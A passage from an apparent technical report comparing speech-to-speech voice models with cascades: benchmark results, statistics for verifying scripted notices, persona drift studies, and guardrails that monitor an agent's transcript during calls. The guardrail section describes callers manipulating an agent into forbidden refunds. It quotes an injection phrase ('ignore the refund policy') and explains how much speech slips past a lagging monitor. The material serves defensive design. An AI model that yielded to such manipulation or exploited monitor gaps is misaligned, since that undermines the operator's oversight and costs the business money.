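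A task score may also reflect the text model behind the voice more than the voice model. OpenAI paired GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra for its Tau3 result. On a similar test, GPT-Live-1 is given extra instructions to hand over task reasoning and tool calls, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. But GPT-Live-1 still chooses the words the caller hears.

The same distinction applies to the results of GPT-Realtime-2, which does its own reasoning. It completed 63% of airline tasks on τ-Voice, another test of customer-service calls, but only 39.8% across all three of the test's subject areas. The low overall score is a good reason not to let the model change bookings unsupervised, but it isn't evidence that the model would misread a greeting.

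OpenAI also reports a test that grades GPT-Live-1's spoken answers to requests full of hesitations and self-corrections. This test comes closer to measuring speech, but the score depends on how well the answer matches the intended meaning, so a paraphrase could score well.

### Matched comparisons with cascades

A cascade and a speech model usually contain different text models, so comparing their scores can't show whether removing the transcript caused any difference. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) addressed this by building a cascade with the same text model for each of three open speech models. Ultravox, for example, contains the text model Llama 3.1 8B, so Billa compared it with a cascade in which the recogniser Whisper passed a transcript to the same Llama model.

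The hypothesis is that the two systems will behave alike whenever the transcript holds everything the task requires. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. The condition is

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0,

which means that once T is known, A adds almost no information about Y. A question about opening hours meets this condition. A question about whether the caller is being sarcastic may not.

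If the hypothesis is right, a speech model and its matching cascade should also make the same mistakes, and Ultravox and its cascade largely did. Billa had the systems sort spoken news stories into four topics. After correcting for chance, agreement between the two was 0.93 out of 1. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared errors the transcript was correct, so the errors came from the text model's judgement rather than from speech recognition.

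Ultravox and its cascade agreed less on common-sense questions (0.78) and on whether a film review was positive (0.75). Agreement between Qwen2-Audio and its cascade was lower, at 0.54 to 0.85 on the same three tasks. Agreement fell for every model on recognising emotion and sarcasm, as the hypothesis predicts. But access to the audio didn't make the open speech models better at recognising emotion. They identified it correctly in 30% to 44% of clips from the television series *Friends*, compared with 52% for a cascade that used a different text model and received only the words.

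Billa also examined the calculations inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio and found that the words of the transcript appear there. The models needed this internal text to do the tasks. So in a sense these models do transcribe the caller's speech, but the shop's software can't check or correct the transcript before the model uses it.

Background noise reduced the cascades' accuracy less. When other voices were as loud as the speaker, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on film reviews fell by 10.2 percentage points, against 2.6 for the strongest cascade. Gemini went from two points ahead in quiet conditions to 5.6 behind. *AHELM* (2025), a broad test of audio models, also found that recognisers were more robust to noise. A simple chain of an OpenAI recogniser and GPT-4o ranked sixth of 17 systems, although it did badly on tasks such as identifying music.

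Neither study tests whether the models follow rules about how they answer. *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment* (Liu and Liu, 2025) comes closer with a test based on Speech-IFEval, which uses requirements a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword.

| System | Requirements test | Delay for a 10-second request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 38.5% | 1.4 seconds |
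| Whisper with Qwen2.5-Instruct | 59.1% | 3.9 seconds |
| Whisper with Llama 3.1 70B | 60.2% | 4.8 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.7% | 2.2 seconds |
| Qwen2-Audio after Liu and Liu's training | 64.5% | 1.8 seconds |

The fairest comparison in this table is between Qwen2.5-Omni and the cascade with Qwen2.5-Instruct, because their text models belong to the same family. Their scores differ by less than two points. Qwen2-Audio improved because it was trained on several spoken versions of each request, with different accents, noise and hesitations, and rewarded for answers that met the requirements and stayed consistent across the versions. A poor score for a speech model may therefore reflect its training more than its design. Even the best system in the table scored less than two-thirds of the available marks.

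Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AzeroS*, went further and trained a speech model to imitate a cascade. They left the text model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unchanged and trained only two small modules that connect it to audio encoders. The text model itself wrote the target answers after reading a transcript. In a second stage, it also received labels for qualities such as emotion, age and gender. They report state-of-the-art results on VoiceBench, a collection of spoken questions and instructions for voice assistants. Evidently, a speech model can do very well on such a benchmark by responding to speech much as its text model responds to writing.

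All these comparisons vary how the request enters the system, but the answer is always text. Qwen2-Audio and AzeroS can't produce speech, and Shao and colleagues suggest adding a separate synthesiser to a model like theirs, which would make it a half-cascade. The results help a developer judge whether a model will understand callers and choose sensible content, but they provide little evidence about control over spoken wording, because there is no speech to compare with a script.

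None of the benchmarks above directly tests whether a speech model says a given sentence word for word. To test this, researchers could give the model a sentence to say, at the start of a call or in the middle of an argument about a refund, and check that the audio contains exactly those words. The nearest measurement is ServiceNow's check of spoken names, codes and amounts. A shop that wants to know how reliably a model says the shop's own notice has to run the test itself.

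### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an insurer takes 200,000 calls a month and its agent delivers a required notice word for word on 99.5% of them. On the other 1,000 calls, the caller hears something else. At 99.99%, that number would fall to 20. To limit failures to 20 a month, the insurer would need evidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

A demonstration of 100 perfect calls doesn't come close. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

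(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Deviations a month at that rate, in 200,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

The insurer needs about 30,000 trials with no deviations to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. One deviation raises the requirement to roughly 47,000 trials.

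The model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A model that fails once in 10,000 calls would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. Even a model that fails once in 100,000 calls, ten times better than required, would pass only about 74% of the time.

Running 30,000 ten-second trials would cost about $250 for the voice layer at GPT-Live-1's launch price of five cents a minute. Paying someone to listen to them would cost more, since five seconds per trial comes to about 42 hours. A speech recogniser could check the clips first, but if it got 2% of words wrong, it would wrongly flag about 13% of correct seven-word notices, leaving a person nearly 4,000 clips to check. It could also miss real mistakes.

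The insurer could use live calls instead, and would have 30,000 in four or five days. The online shop, with 2,000 calls a day, would need 15 days. In both cases, callers would hear any failures while the company was still counting them.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble future calls. If all 30,000 begin with the same recorded "Hello", the result may not apply to calls that begin differently. Even if the trials match the insurer's real callers, the bound is weaker for small groups. If 2% of callers speak Spanish, only 600 trials would involve Spanish speakers, and no failures in those trials would leave a possible failure rate of 0.5% for them. The overall bound of 0.01% could still be correct if the failures were concentrated among Spanish speakers.

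Trials of one model version are poor evidence about the next, because the new version may behave differently. An insurer that adopted GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026, its update in July, GPT-Live-1 in September and GPT-Live-1.1 in November would have needed four rounds of testing, or 120,000 clean trials, in under seven months. Staying on one fixed version avoids repeating the trials for as long as the supplier keeps that version available.

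Editing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the model. OpenAI warns in its prompting guide that small changes in wording can greatly alter what gpt-realtime-2 does. The model also follows instructions more literally than earlier models, so developers who switch to it have to restructure some prompts. In the guide's example, "Always ask for confirmation before doing anything" can make the agent ask permission even to look up an order. Following instructions more literally should help with a scripted notice, but a rule elsewhere in the prompt, such as "always answer the caller's question first", could now override the notice more often. The insurer would have to test the notice again after adding such a rule, even if the notice itself hadn't changed.

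## Keeping a persona in a speech-to-speech model

The shop can compare a recording notice, which lasts about three seconds, with an approved sentence. A persona such as "warm, patient and brief" has to last the whole call, and the shop can't check it the same way because thousands of different replies would fit. A reply with suitable words can also have the wrong tone of voice.

### What makes up a spoken persona

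A written persona has a role, some facts and a way of using words. A spoken persona also has a voice, an accent, a pace and listening habits, such as how often the agent says "mm-hmm". Developers control these traits in different ways in GPT-Live and similar models.

| Part of the persona | The shop's agent | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Role and facts | Works for the shop and knows its returns policy | The prompt, and data sent during the call |
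| Vocabulary and register | Short sentences, contractions, no slang | The prompt, including any sample phrases |
| Basic sound of the voice | Warm, medium pitch | The chosen voice |
| Accent | Light Australian | The chosen voice, which a prompt can adjust |
| Pace and emotion | Calm and unhurried | The prompt, within the range of the voice |
| Listening habits | Murmurs occasionally, stops when interrupted | Training, which a prompt can adjust |

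A prompt can only bring out what the model has learned to do. In *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni could produce a North American accent when asked, but not an Indian one. When no emotion or accent was specified, most of the models tested sounded happy or neutral, with a North American accent. A shop that wants a cheerful American agent may therefore get one by default and overestimate how well its prompt works.

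### Describing behaviour instead of scripting it

For ordinary replies, OpenAI advises GPT-Live developers to describe the behaviour they want and let the model choose the words. In its starter prompt, OpenAI names the assistant and the service, asks for a warm, unhurried manner, and tells the model to acknowledge frustration briefly before moving to the next step. Separate policies cover backchannels and interruptions.

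OpenAI shows how to set register with two prompts for the same product return. One asks for contractions and everyday phrases, and the other asks for complete sentences and precise vocabulary. Both tell the model to keep every fact and qualification. Without that instruction, a casual agent might turn "You can return it within 30 days if you haven't worn it" into "Sure, just send it back."

Prompts can specify listening habits in detail. A sample prompt for a fitness coach calls for eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. Another, for a fractions tutor, calls for listening sounds that don't reveal whether the learner's answer is right. The shop could adapt the tutor's instruction for calls about refunds, where a caller might take "mm-hmm" as a yes. These instructions can also conflict. For example, a rule against all overlapping speech may suppress the backchannels that another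 part of the prompt calls for.

In its guide to gpt-realtime-2, OpenAI warns that a vague instruction such as "Sound Australian" can make the accent drift or even cause the model to change language. It recommends asking for a light Australian accent that stays steady from the first word to the last, and stating separately which language to use. The Realtime API's speed setting only changes how fast the audio plays, so a developer who wants to change the delivery has to describe it in the prompt.

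### Sample phrases

Developers can also give the model sample phrases to show how the agent should talk. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) calls these "anchor examples", which convey style, brevity and tone without dictating each response. The shop might supply "On it" for acknowledgement and "That's frustrating, let's fix it" for sympathy. It could also give different examples for each stage of the call.

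The model follows such phrases closely, sometimes too closely. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, it kept confirming things with "Got it." OpenAI suggests adding a variety rule, such as "Do not repeat the same sentence twice." But that rule could also lead the model to reword a refund condition when a caller asks to hear it again, so OpenAI suggests exempting phrases the company needs for legal or brand reasons.

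Sample phrases are therefore useful for controlling manner but poor for controlling exact wording. For text that the model must repeat, the guide recommends that the developer's software return a structured record, with one field for the words and another marked "require_repeat_verbatim". The model is less likely to paraphrase or shorten these records because they resemble the tool results in its training data. OpenAI gives no failure rates for this technique.

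### Making a voice from a description

Developers using GPT-Live can choose a built-in voice, create one from a recording or describe the voice they want, which OpenAI calls prompt-to-voice. The description covers qualities such as age, pitch, texture and accent, and the developer also supplies a sample text in the language the voice will speak. For a bilingual voice, the sample should contain both languages.

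One of OpenAI's examples is a storyteller in his fifties with a strong Minnesota accent. The description specifies prominent, rounded long "o" sounds, and the sample text has many words with them, including "snow", "boat", "road", "yellow" and "ghost". A separate personality prompt calls for calm speech, a little dry humour, and replies of two or three sentences.

The same voice can play very different characters. OpenAI uses one bright, high-pitched voice for both a squeaky forest sprite and a horror performer who plays a frightened human and a whispering creature. This flexibility is useful for games, but it means that a shop has to listen to a voice together with its own prompt, in the kinds of conversation its customers will have. According to the gpt-realtime-2 guide, prompting "cannot fully replace voice design" when a brand needs a consistent voice or a faithful accent, and even a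 well-chosen voice may not stay consistent during a call.

### Amazon's simulated employees

Amazon compared a speech-to-speech model with a cascade on personas much harder to keep than a friendly shop assistant. *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets managers rehearse difficult conversations, such as performance reviews, with an AI that plays the employee. The employee can be direct, passive or analytical, and can react defensively, withdraw or become distressed. Many of these roles require the agent to resist what the manager says, whereas an ordinary assistant tries to be helpful.

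The speech-to-speech model was Amazon's Nova Sonic 2. The cascade used Amazon Transcribe for speech recognition, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the replies and Amazon Polly for the voice. The researchers combined the nine types of employee with three employee profiles and created 162 scenarios. A language model wrote the manager's lines, a synthesiser spoke them, and both systems received the same recordings. After a reviewer removed 14 sessions that went off topic or ended early, 148 pairs of conversations remained.

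Four language models then scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. The table shows the difference between the two systems' average scores. The researchers call a difference marginal below 0.5 points, moderate from 0.5 to 1.5 and substantial above 1.5.

| Quality | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nova Pro | MiniMax M2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role adherence | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial |
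| Authenticity | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial |
| Directive compliance | Substantial | Marginal | Substantial | Substantial |
| Language pattern | Substantial | Marginal | Substantial | Substantial |
| Feedback reception | Moderate | Moderate | Marginal | Marginal |
| Timeline pushback | Marginal | Moderate | Marginal | Marginal |
| Authority response | Marginal | Marginal | Marginal | Moderate |
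| Initial reaction | Marginal | Marginal | Marginal | Marginal |
| Stakeholder response | Marginal | Marginal | Marginal | Marginal |

The cascade scored higher wherever the gap was substantial. Role adherence means staying in character as an employee and not behaving like an assistant. Authenticity means keeping the same personality throughout. Directive compliance covers following instructions while in character, and language pattern covers word choice, sentence structure and tone. Nova Sonic did about as well as the cascade on the employee's first reaction and on responses to feedback from colleagues, so its main weakness was sustaining the role.

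A judge might favour a system from its own family. Nova Pro, from the same family as Nova Sonic, was the only judge to find marginal gaps in directive compliance and language pattern. Claude Opus could have been biased the other way, but MiniMax and GLM-5, which are from neither system's family, agreed with it on all four of the largest gaps.

Three people also scored 54 of the conversations without knowing which system had produced them. The language-model judge agreed with them more closely (0.81 out of 1, after correcting for chance) than they agreed with one another (0.67). But they scored only six of the nine qualities, excluding directive compliance. They also worked from transcripts, so their scores don't show whether a distressed employee sounded distressed. Nova Sonic scored 4.43 out of 5 on an automatic measure of how natural speech sounds, and the cascade scored 4.41.

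The researchers couldn't publish the systems' absolute scores because of limits on data sharing, so a gap of 1.6 points could separate excellent from adequate performance, or adequate from very bad. They do report that Nova Sonic remained effective in straightforward scenarios and only occasionally broke character in complex ones. A shop whose agent only has to be calm and polite therefore has less reason to worry than a company that needs its agent to play a convincing, evasive employee.

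### What the better persona cost

Nova Sonic took a median of 1.4 seconds to begin speaking, compared with 4.2 for the cascade. In the slowest 1% of turns, the delay was at least 2.8 seconds for Nova Sonic and 7.6 for the cascade. The study's average of 7.0 seconds for the cascade, which excludes those slowest turns, can't be right. If half the delays were at most 4.2 seconds and the rest at most 7.6, the average couldn't exceed 5.9.

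Either way, this cascade was slow compared with Apple's ChipChat, which took about 0.9 seconds, so Amazon's figures reflect these particular components more than cascades in general. A typical ten-turn session cost an estimated $0.39 with the cascade and $0.05 with Nova Sonic. Sonnet accounted for $0.19 of the cascade's cost, Polly for $0.18 and Transcribe for $0.02.

Amazon chose the cascade because it valued a consistent persona and good reasoning over speed. More than 40,000 managers used it over six months, in over 54,000 sessions, and 22% of the managers came back. The median session lasted 135 seconds. Many managers were willing to try a slow system, but Amazon didn't offer the faster system to a comparison group, so the figures don't show whether managers would have preferred it.

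### Does the design explain the gap?

The cascade and Nova Sonic differed in both language ability and design. To find out which mattered, Wu and colleagues replaced Sonnet with Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker text model. The two versions of the cascade were statistically equivalent on all nine qualities except initial reaction. The researchers conclude that the persona advantage comes from the cascade's architecture, which lets any adequate text model follow an explicit prompt.

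The swap shows that the cascade could win without Sonnet. But even if Haiku is weaker than Sonnet, it could still be better at playing a role than the language model inside Nova Sonic. The cascade would then win with either Claude model, even if the design made no difference.

The test of equivalence was also generous, because it allowed a difference of up to one point. Let S and H be the average scores of the cascade with Sonnet and with Haiku, and N the score of Nova Sonic. On a quality with a substantial gap,

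S − N > 1.5 and |S − H| < 1, so H − N > 0.5.

These results show only that Haiku beat Nova Sonic by more than half a point, which could be a third of Sonnet's lead. The actual margin may have been much larger.

A better test would put the same language model in both designs, as Billa did when comparing how speech models and cascades understand spoken questions. Matching the language models raised agreement between Ultravox and a cascade on common-sense questions from 0.65 to 0.78, so the mismatch had made the designs look more different than they were. Billa didn't test personas, but Amazon could use his method to test them. If the language model inside Nova Sonic isn't available separately, a text model from the same family would be a closer match than Claude.

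The prompt may also have contributed. Amazon's role-playing prompt includes an instruction to write the employee's private thoughts and feelings alongside each spoken line. A cascade can keep those notes in the text model's history, where they may help it stay in character, and send only the spoken line to the synthesiser. The study doesn't measure how much this contributed. If it helped a lot, that would be an advantage of having a text stage, though a speech model with a hidden text stream might be able to do the same.

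The cause of the gap matters for predicting how the next generation will perform, because if the gap comes from language ability, a speech model with better language ability could close it. The cause may not matter to a company choosing between these two products.

### Changing only the text model

*RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative comparison. It tests five models that take in speech directly and four cascades that differ only in the size of their text model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Each system played 310 roles in conversations averaging about 22 turns, under pressure to break character or contradict earlier statements. A language model checked the replies against criteria written for each turn, and its verdicts matched those of human judges 94.55% of the time.

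| System | Persona criteria met | Average turn of first persona failure | Emotion matched in the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 50.6% | 5.6 | 10.0% |
| Cascade, 2 billion parameters | 58.6% | 6.0 | 13.0% |
| Cascade, 4 billion | 68.4% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69.5% | 8.8 | 13.8% |
| Cascade, 9 billion | 73.2% | 9.1 | 13.5% |
| Cascade, 27 billion | 80.3% | 10.4 | 14.1% |

Changing the text model while keeping the same architecture moved the persona score by almost 22 percentage points. Qwen3-Omni beat the two smaller cascades and lost to the two larger ones. These results fit the idea that language ability matters a great deal, and they make the architectural explanation of Amazon's result less convincing. They don't rule out an effect of design, since Qwen3-Omni contains a different language model from the cascades and also writes its replies as text before voicing them.

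An earlier test had a similar result. In *SpeechRole*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had systems play 98 characters from films, television, games and animation. They divided each system's score by the score of a high-quality reference answer, so 1 means equally good. On keeping a character's personality in English, three cascades with the same recogniser and synthesiser but different text models scored from 0.786 to 0.951. The speech model GPT-4o Audio scored 0.774, and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.388.

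Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni on role-playing conversations, which raised its score to 0.591 in English and from 0.473 to 0.777 in Chinese. The Chinese score was slightly higher than all three open cascades' scores. The model did almost as well on characters absent from its training, so it had learned something about playing roles in general. A speech model's weak persona can therefore be partly due to too little training on role-playing.

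### PersonaPlex and training for a role

*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) adds a choice of role and voice to Moshi, Kyutai's full-duplex model, which could play only one role in one voice. Before a conversation begins, the developer supplies a written role and a short voice sample. The system puts the role into the text stream, where Moshi normally writes its own words, while keeping the agent's audio silent. It puts the voice sample into the agent's audio stream while filling the text stream with padding. The model then holds the conversation in that role and voice.

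The model learned to use these prompts from about 105,000 customer-service conversations and 39,000 question-and-answer conversations, which language models wrote and synthesisers voiced. Training took only six hours on eight graphics processors. The team tested the model on 50 service roles with seven questions each. In one question, a customer asks a health insurer's agent to confirm an identification number with one digit wrong. Others test the model's response to rudeness, or to a request that the company can't fulfil.

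GPT-4o gave PersonaPlex an average score of 4.48 out of 5, compared with 1.75 for Moshi and 4.73 for Google's Gemini Live. PersonaPlex also copied the sample voice far better, with a similarity score of 0.57 against Moshi's 0.10. Since PersonaPlex and Moshi have essentially the same architecture, most of the improvement must come from training and the new kind of prompt.

Each of those questions was a single turn, however, and PersonaPlex has done much worse in longer tests, coming last in RoleBreak. One possible reason is that its training examples were at most 164 seconds long. Its synthetic training also cast it only as a service agent or a teacher. *SpokenUS* (2026) reports that when PersonaPlex was given the part of a customer seeking help, it often slipped back into acting as the assistant.

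Newer methods train the model in conversations where the other speaker responds to what it says. *CharDuplex* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a full-duplex model with a simulated user who could question or interrupt its answers. The model was rewarded for staying in character, answering coherently and responding promptly. It beat PersonaPlex on all four measures the team took from SpeechRole, including consistency of personality and knowledge. The rewards for character were based on the text of the conversation, so the model learned more about what its character would say than how it would sound. The model also writes each reply as text for a separate module to voice, so the results don't show that a model can keep a persona without using text.

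### Losing a tone of voice within four turns

A persona's manner of speaking can disappear even sooner than its role. Lin and colleagues told five speech models to keep a particular emotion, accent, volume or speed throughout a conversation, then talked to each for four turns. They tested ten styles on 100 topics. If IFⱼ is the percentage of replies in the right style at turn j, their measure of decline is

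D = ⅓ Σⱼ₌₂⁴ max(IF₁ − IFⱼ, 0),

the average drop from the first turn over the next three. For GPT-4o mini, told to speak sadly, the drop was 65.3 percentage points. It was 26.7 for GPT-4o and 21.3 for Gemini Live. Some styles lasted much better, and Gemini Live kept up an Indian accent without any decline.

The models could still recall the instruction. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini which style it was supposed to use, it correctly answered "sad" every time. Asking it to restate the style before each reply cut its decline from 65.3 points to 30.3. In Step-Audio 2 mini, an open model whose internal calculations the researchers could inspect, the share of attention given to the style instruction fell from about 8% in the first turn to under 0.6% in the fourth. This is consistent with the loss of style but doesn't prove that the drop in attention caused it.

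A cascade in the same experiment declined by no more than 3 points on emotion. But its synthesiser received the style instruction with every reply, while the speech models normally received it once. Some of the cascade's advantage therefore came from repetition, which a developer can also try with a speech model. A cascade makes it easy to attach the same instruction to every sentence automatically, without the caller hearing it.

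Most models also followed a style less often when it was in the system message, where developers usually put a persona, than when the user asked for it. For sadness, the first-turn success rate fell by about 30 points for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-4o mini. These models predate GPT-Live, so the shop can't assume its agent will behave the same way. It can easily check by comparing the agent's voice in the first and fifth minutes of recorded calls.

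A text stage doesn't ensure the right emotion either. In RoleBreak, no system matched the required emotion in more than 14.7% of the turns that called for one, and the largest cascade did hardly better than the smallest. Automatic emotion detectors are imprecise, and the one in *Style Amnesia* agreed only moderately with people (0.48). Still, a better text model evidently doesn't make the synthesiser better at expressing emotion.

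### Staying in role through a long call

In Amazon's study, both designs kept to the assigned personality less well after about 15 turns, though the cascade did so better than the speech-to-speech model. Text-only models have the same problem. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) examines it by giving different models the same personas and the same long series of questions, and Wang and colleagues cite it among studies showing that personas can become less consistent as a conversation gets longer.

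Wang and colleagues' own figures are harder to interpret as drift. Their best system first broke its persona at turn 10.4 on average, less than halfway through a typical conversation. But a system with a constant 8% chance of failing in each turn would produce about the same average without getting worse over time. If failures become more common as a call goes on, reminders or a fresh session may help, but if they are equally likely at any point, the shop needs a better prompt or model.

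The caller's tone of voice, which a transcript would remove, may also affect how well a speech-to-speech model keeps its persona. The researchers gave PersonaPlex the same words from callers who sounded neutral, sad, happy or angry. It met 50.6% of the persona criteria with neutral callers and 56.0% with angry ones. The differences are modest and come from one model, but they suggest that tests with calm, synthetic callers may not predict how an agent behaves with upset customers.

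One way to limit drift is to keep giving the model directions. *SteerablePlex* (Zheng, Züfle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether speech models could play a caller who pursues four goals in a set order during a two-minute conversation. PersonaPlex sounded the most natural of the systems tested but completed the fewest goals. GPT-Realtime followed most individual instructions but often failed to complete all four goals in order.

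The researchers then trained PersonaPlex to accept instructions during the conversation. A text model monitors the conversation and checks every two seconds whether the speech model needs direction. If it does, the text model inserts a short instruction, such as "Ask for a latte", into the speech model's text stream. Rewarding PersonaPlex only for completing its goals would have encouraged it to blurt out the requested content or talk over the other person, so the researchers also rewarded natural conversation and good turn-taking.

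After training on conversations with several instructions, the directed model completed more goals than GPT-Realtime, and more often in the right order. It also handled pauses and interruptions better than the original PersonaPlex, though it responded a little more slowly and made fewer listening sounds. The shop could try something similar with GPT-Live by sending a short reminder through session.instructions.append every few minutes, preferably while the agent is silent, because the command can cut off its speech.

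## Checking speech before or while it is heard

A reminder makes mistakes less likely, but the caller still hears any that the agent makes. To catch them, the shop needs a guardrail, a check outside the model that can block, interrupt or redirect what the agent says. One kind checks the transcript while the caller listens and interrupts when it finds a problem. The other holds back the agent's audio and plays only what passes the check.

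An agent speaking at 150 words a minute says 2.5 words a second. If a check takes 0.8 seconds and the caller is already listening, she hears the forbidden words and about two more before the software can act. Holding the audio until the check finishes prevents this, but delays the start of every reply by at least 0.8 seconds. Hall's planning figure for a speech-to-speech model is a delay of under 500 milliseconds. Adding 0.8 seconds could bring it to about 1.3 seconds, which is slower than a well-made streaming cascade.

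Interrupting two words late may not help much. If the agent says, "I've refunded the delivery charge, as a gesture of goodwill," the caller has heard the whole promise by the word "charge". A check that recognises the promise at that point can only cut off the rest of the sentence.

### The model's head start

Both costs shrink if the model produces speech faster than the caller hears it. Let T be the time from when the model produces a word to when the software can act on it, and L the lead, the time between producing the word and playing it. The caller then hears about

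2.5 × max(T − L, 0)

words too many. If the software holds the audio, max(T − L, 0) is also the extra delay in seconds.

Turn-based speech models generate audio ahead of playback. According to OpenAI's *Realtime*, a reference page for the Realtime API, the server produces audio "faster than realtime", so an application often has audio that it hasn't played yet. OpenAI doesn't give the speed. If a model produced speech twice as fast as people speak, a word two seconds into the reply would be ready a second early, which is enough time for a 0.8-second check. The check would come too late for anything in the first 1.6 seconds, or about four words, which is where a "Yes" usually comes.

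The guardrails in OpenAI's software kit for building agents check the transcript after every 100 characters and again when the reply is complete, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*. The guide says this "often" cuts off unsafe speech before the user hears it, because speaking a text usually takes longer than generating it. A hundred characters is roughly 17 English words, or almost seven seconds of speech. A model that worked at twice the speed of speech would need about 3.4 seconds to write them. If the check then took 0.8 seconds, the caller would have heard ten words by the time the software could act. At ten times the speed of speech, the caller would have heard three or four. Developers can set a shorter interval, but the software then has to run more checks.

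A full-duplex model can't build up the same lead, because it has to listen while it speaks. A turn-based model starts with the caller's complete turn u, and can then generate its audio tokens as fast as the hardware allows. In a full-duplex model, the caller's audio is still arriving, so the probability of each token is

P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, u₁ … uₜ₋₁, c).

The model can't determine what it will say in the fifth second until it has heard what the caller says in the fourth second. Moshi, which runs in 80-millisecond steps, works this way.

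OpenAI hasn't published GPT-Live's generation speed, but its engineers' account also suggests that there is little room to delay audio. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) write that a turn-based system could tolerate some variation in when audio arrived, while a live one has to deliver every frame on schedule. They kept buffering to a minimum throughout the system, and a check that holds audio back adds some of that buffering back.

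With little or no lead, a 0.8-second check can do little better than two extra words. Waiting for 100 characters would be far too slow, because the agent would take almost seven seconds to say them. OpenAI sends GPT-Live's transcript in short fragments, which an application can check as they arrive. However, OpenAI warns that delivery can be uneven, and a late fragment adds to T.

Some full-duplex designs can generate text ahead of the audio, even though they can't generate the audio itself early. The talker in *An LLM Is All You Need* has a 240-millisecond text lead, which would reduce the excess from two words to between one and two.

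### Watching the transcript during a call

OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes how to build a guardrail that works during playback. The shop's server can follow the call through a sideband, a second connection to the session that carries transcripts and commands while the live audio takes another route. Suppose a caller has talked the agent into refunding a delivery charge, which the shop's policy forbids. The guardrail would work as follows:

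1. The server collects fragments of both transcripts. It checks the caller's words for attempts to manipulate the agent, and the agent's words for claims the shop can't support.
2. A small, fast model judges the text while the conversation continues, and returns a simple result such as "triggered: true".
3. If the check triggers, the application marks the refund request as blocked. It consults that mark before it runs any tool or changes any record, including work already in the queue.
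4. The application cancels related jobs where it can, and discards any results that arrive late.
5. It logs the decision and sends the model a corrective instruction through session.instructions.append.

OpenAI's sample instruction tells the model to stop speaking immediately, refuse briefly and then wait. The application has to write this instruction itself and must not include the caller's words, because the model treats the whole text as an instruction from the developer. Otherwise, a caller could say "ignore the refund policy" and the application would pass that to the model as a developer instruction.

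The third step is the most dependable because it works whatever the model says. The shop's software controls the refund, and if it keeps the refund blocked whenever the check fails or times out, a slow check can't cause a refund to be issued. The caller may still have heard a promise, which could itself cost the shop money, as happened to Air Canada.

The model may not follow the corrective instruction, just as it may not follow any other. OpenAI describes GPT-Live-1.1 as better at following instructions than its predecessor, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), so it should comply more often. But the caller will already have heard the words that prompted the correction, even if the model complies immediately.

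### Stopping the sound without stopping the model

Developers who move from the Realtime API to GPT-Live lose several commands that a guardrail can use. LiveKit says that no client event in GPT-Live "creates, cancels, or truncates a response".

| What the shop's software needs to do | Realtime API | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|
| Check the caller's request before the model answers | Turn off automatic replies, then ask for one | No equivalent, because the model starts its own turns |
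| Stop the model generating a reply | Send response.cancel | Send an instruction to stop, which the model may not follow |
| Remove audio the caller hasn't heard | Clear the server's output buffer or the application's player | Clear or mute the application's player or media relay |
| Remove unheard words from the model's context | Send conversation.item.truncate | No equivalent, because the application can only add to the context |

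The check in the first row matters when the caller's request is itself the problem. With the Realtime API, the shop can detect an attempt to manipulate the agent before the agent speaks. GPT-Live doesn't offer this option. The check relies on a transcript of the caller from a separate recogniser, which OpenAI advises developers to treat as a rough guide to what the model heard. It also delays every reply.

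Once GPT-Live has started a forbidden sentence, the application can only stop the caller from hearing the rest. OpenAI tells developers to mute or drop the model's output, discard any queued audio, and send the corrective instruction. Developers must then decide when to turn the sound back on. The acknowledgment of the instruction doesn't mean it is safe to resume, because the model may still be finishing the old sentence. Waiting too long could cut off the start of the apology. One cautious rule would be to wait for a pause and then hold the next stretch of speech until its transcript has passed the check.

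The application can mute the model only if it controls part of the path the audio takes. OpenAI's *Connect a server to GPT-Live* recommends WebRTC, the technology browsers use for live calls, which lets the shop mute the sound in its own web page. Over a WebSocket, the audio passes through the shop's server, which can withhold it. But if the shop connects its phone line directly to OpenAI, its server receives only transcripts and copies of the audio. The server can then end the session or ask the model to stop, but it can't silence the agent for two seconds unless the shop also runs a media relay, a program that the live audio passes through.

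This affects what the shop can promise its lawyers. The software could mute a rule-breaking agent on the shop's website but fail to mute it on the phone line, even though both use the same model, prompt and check.

### Holding speech until it passes

For most applications, OpenAI recommends checking the transcript while the conversation continues. If the caller must not hear certain speech at all, the application has to put a buffer between the model and the caller. OpenAI's procedure for GPT-Live has four stages:

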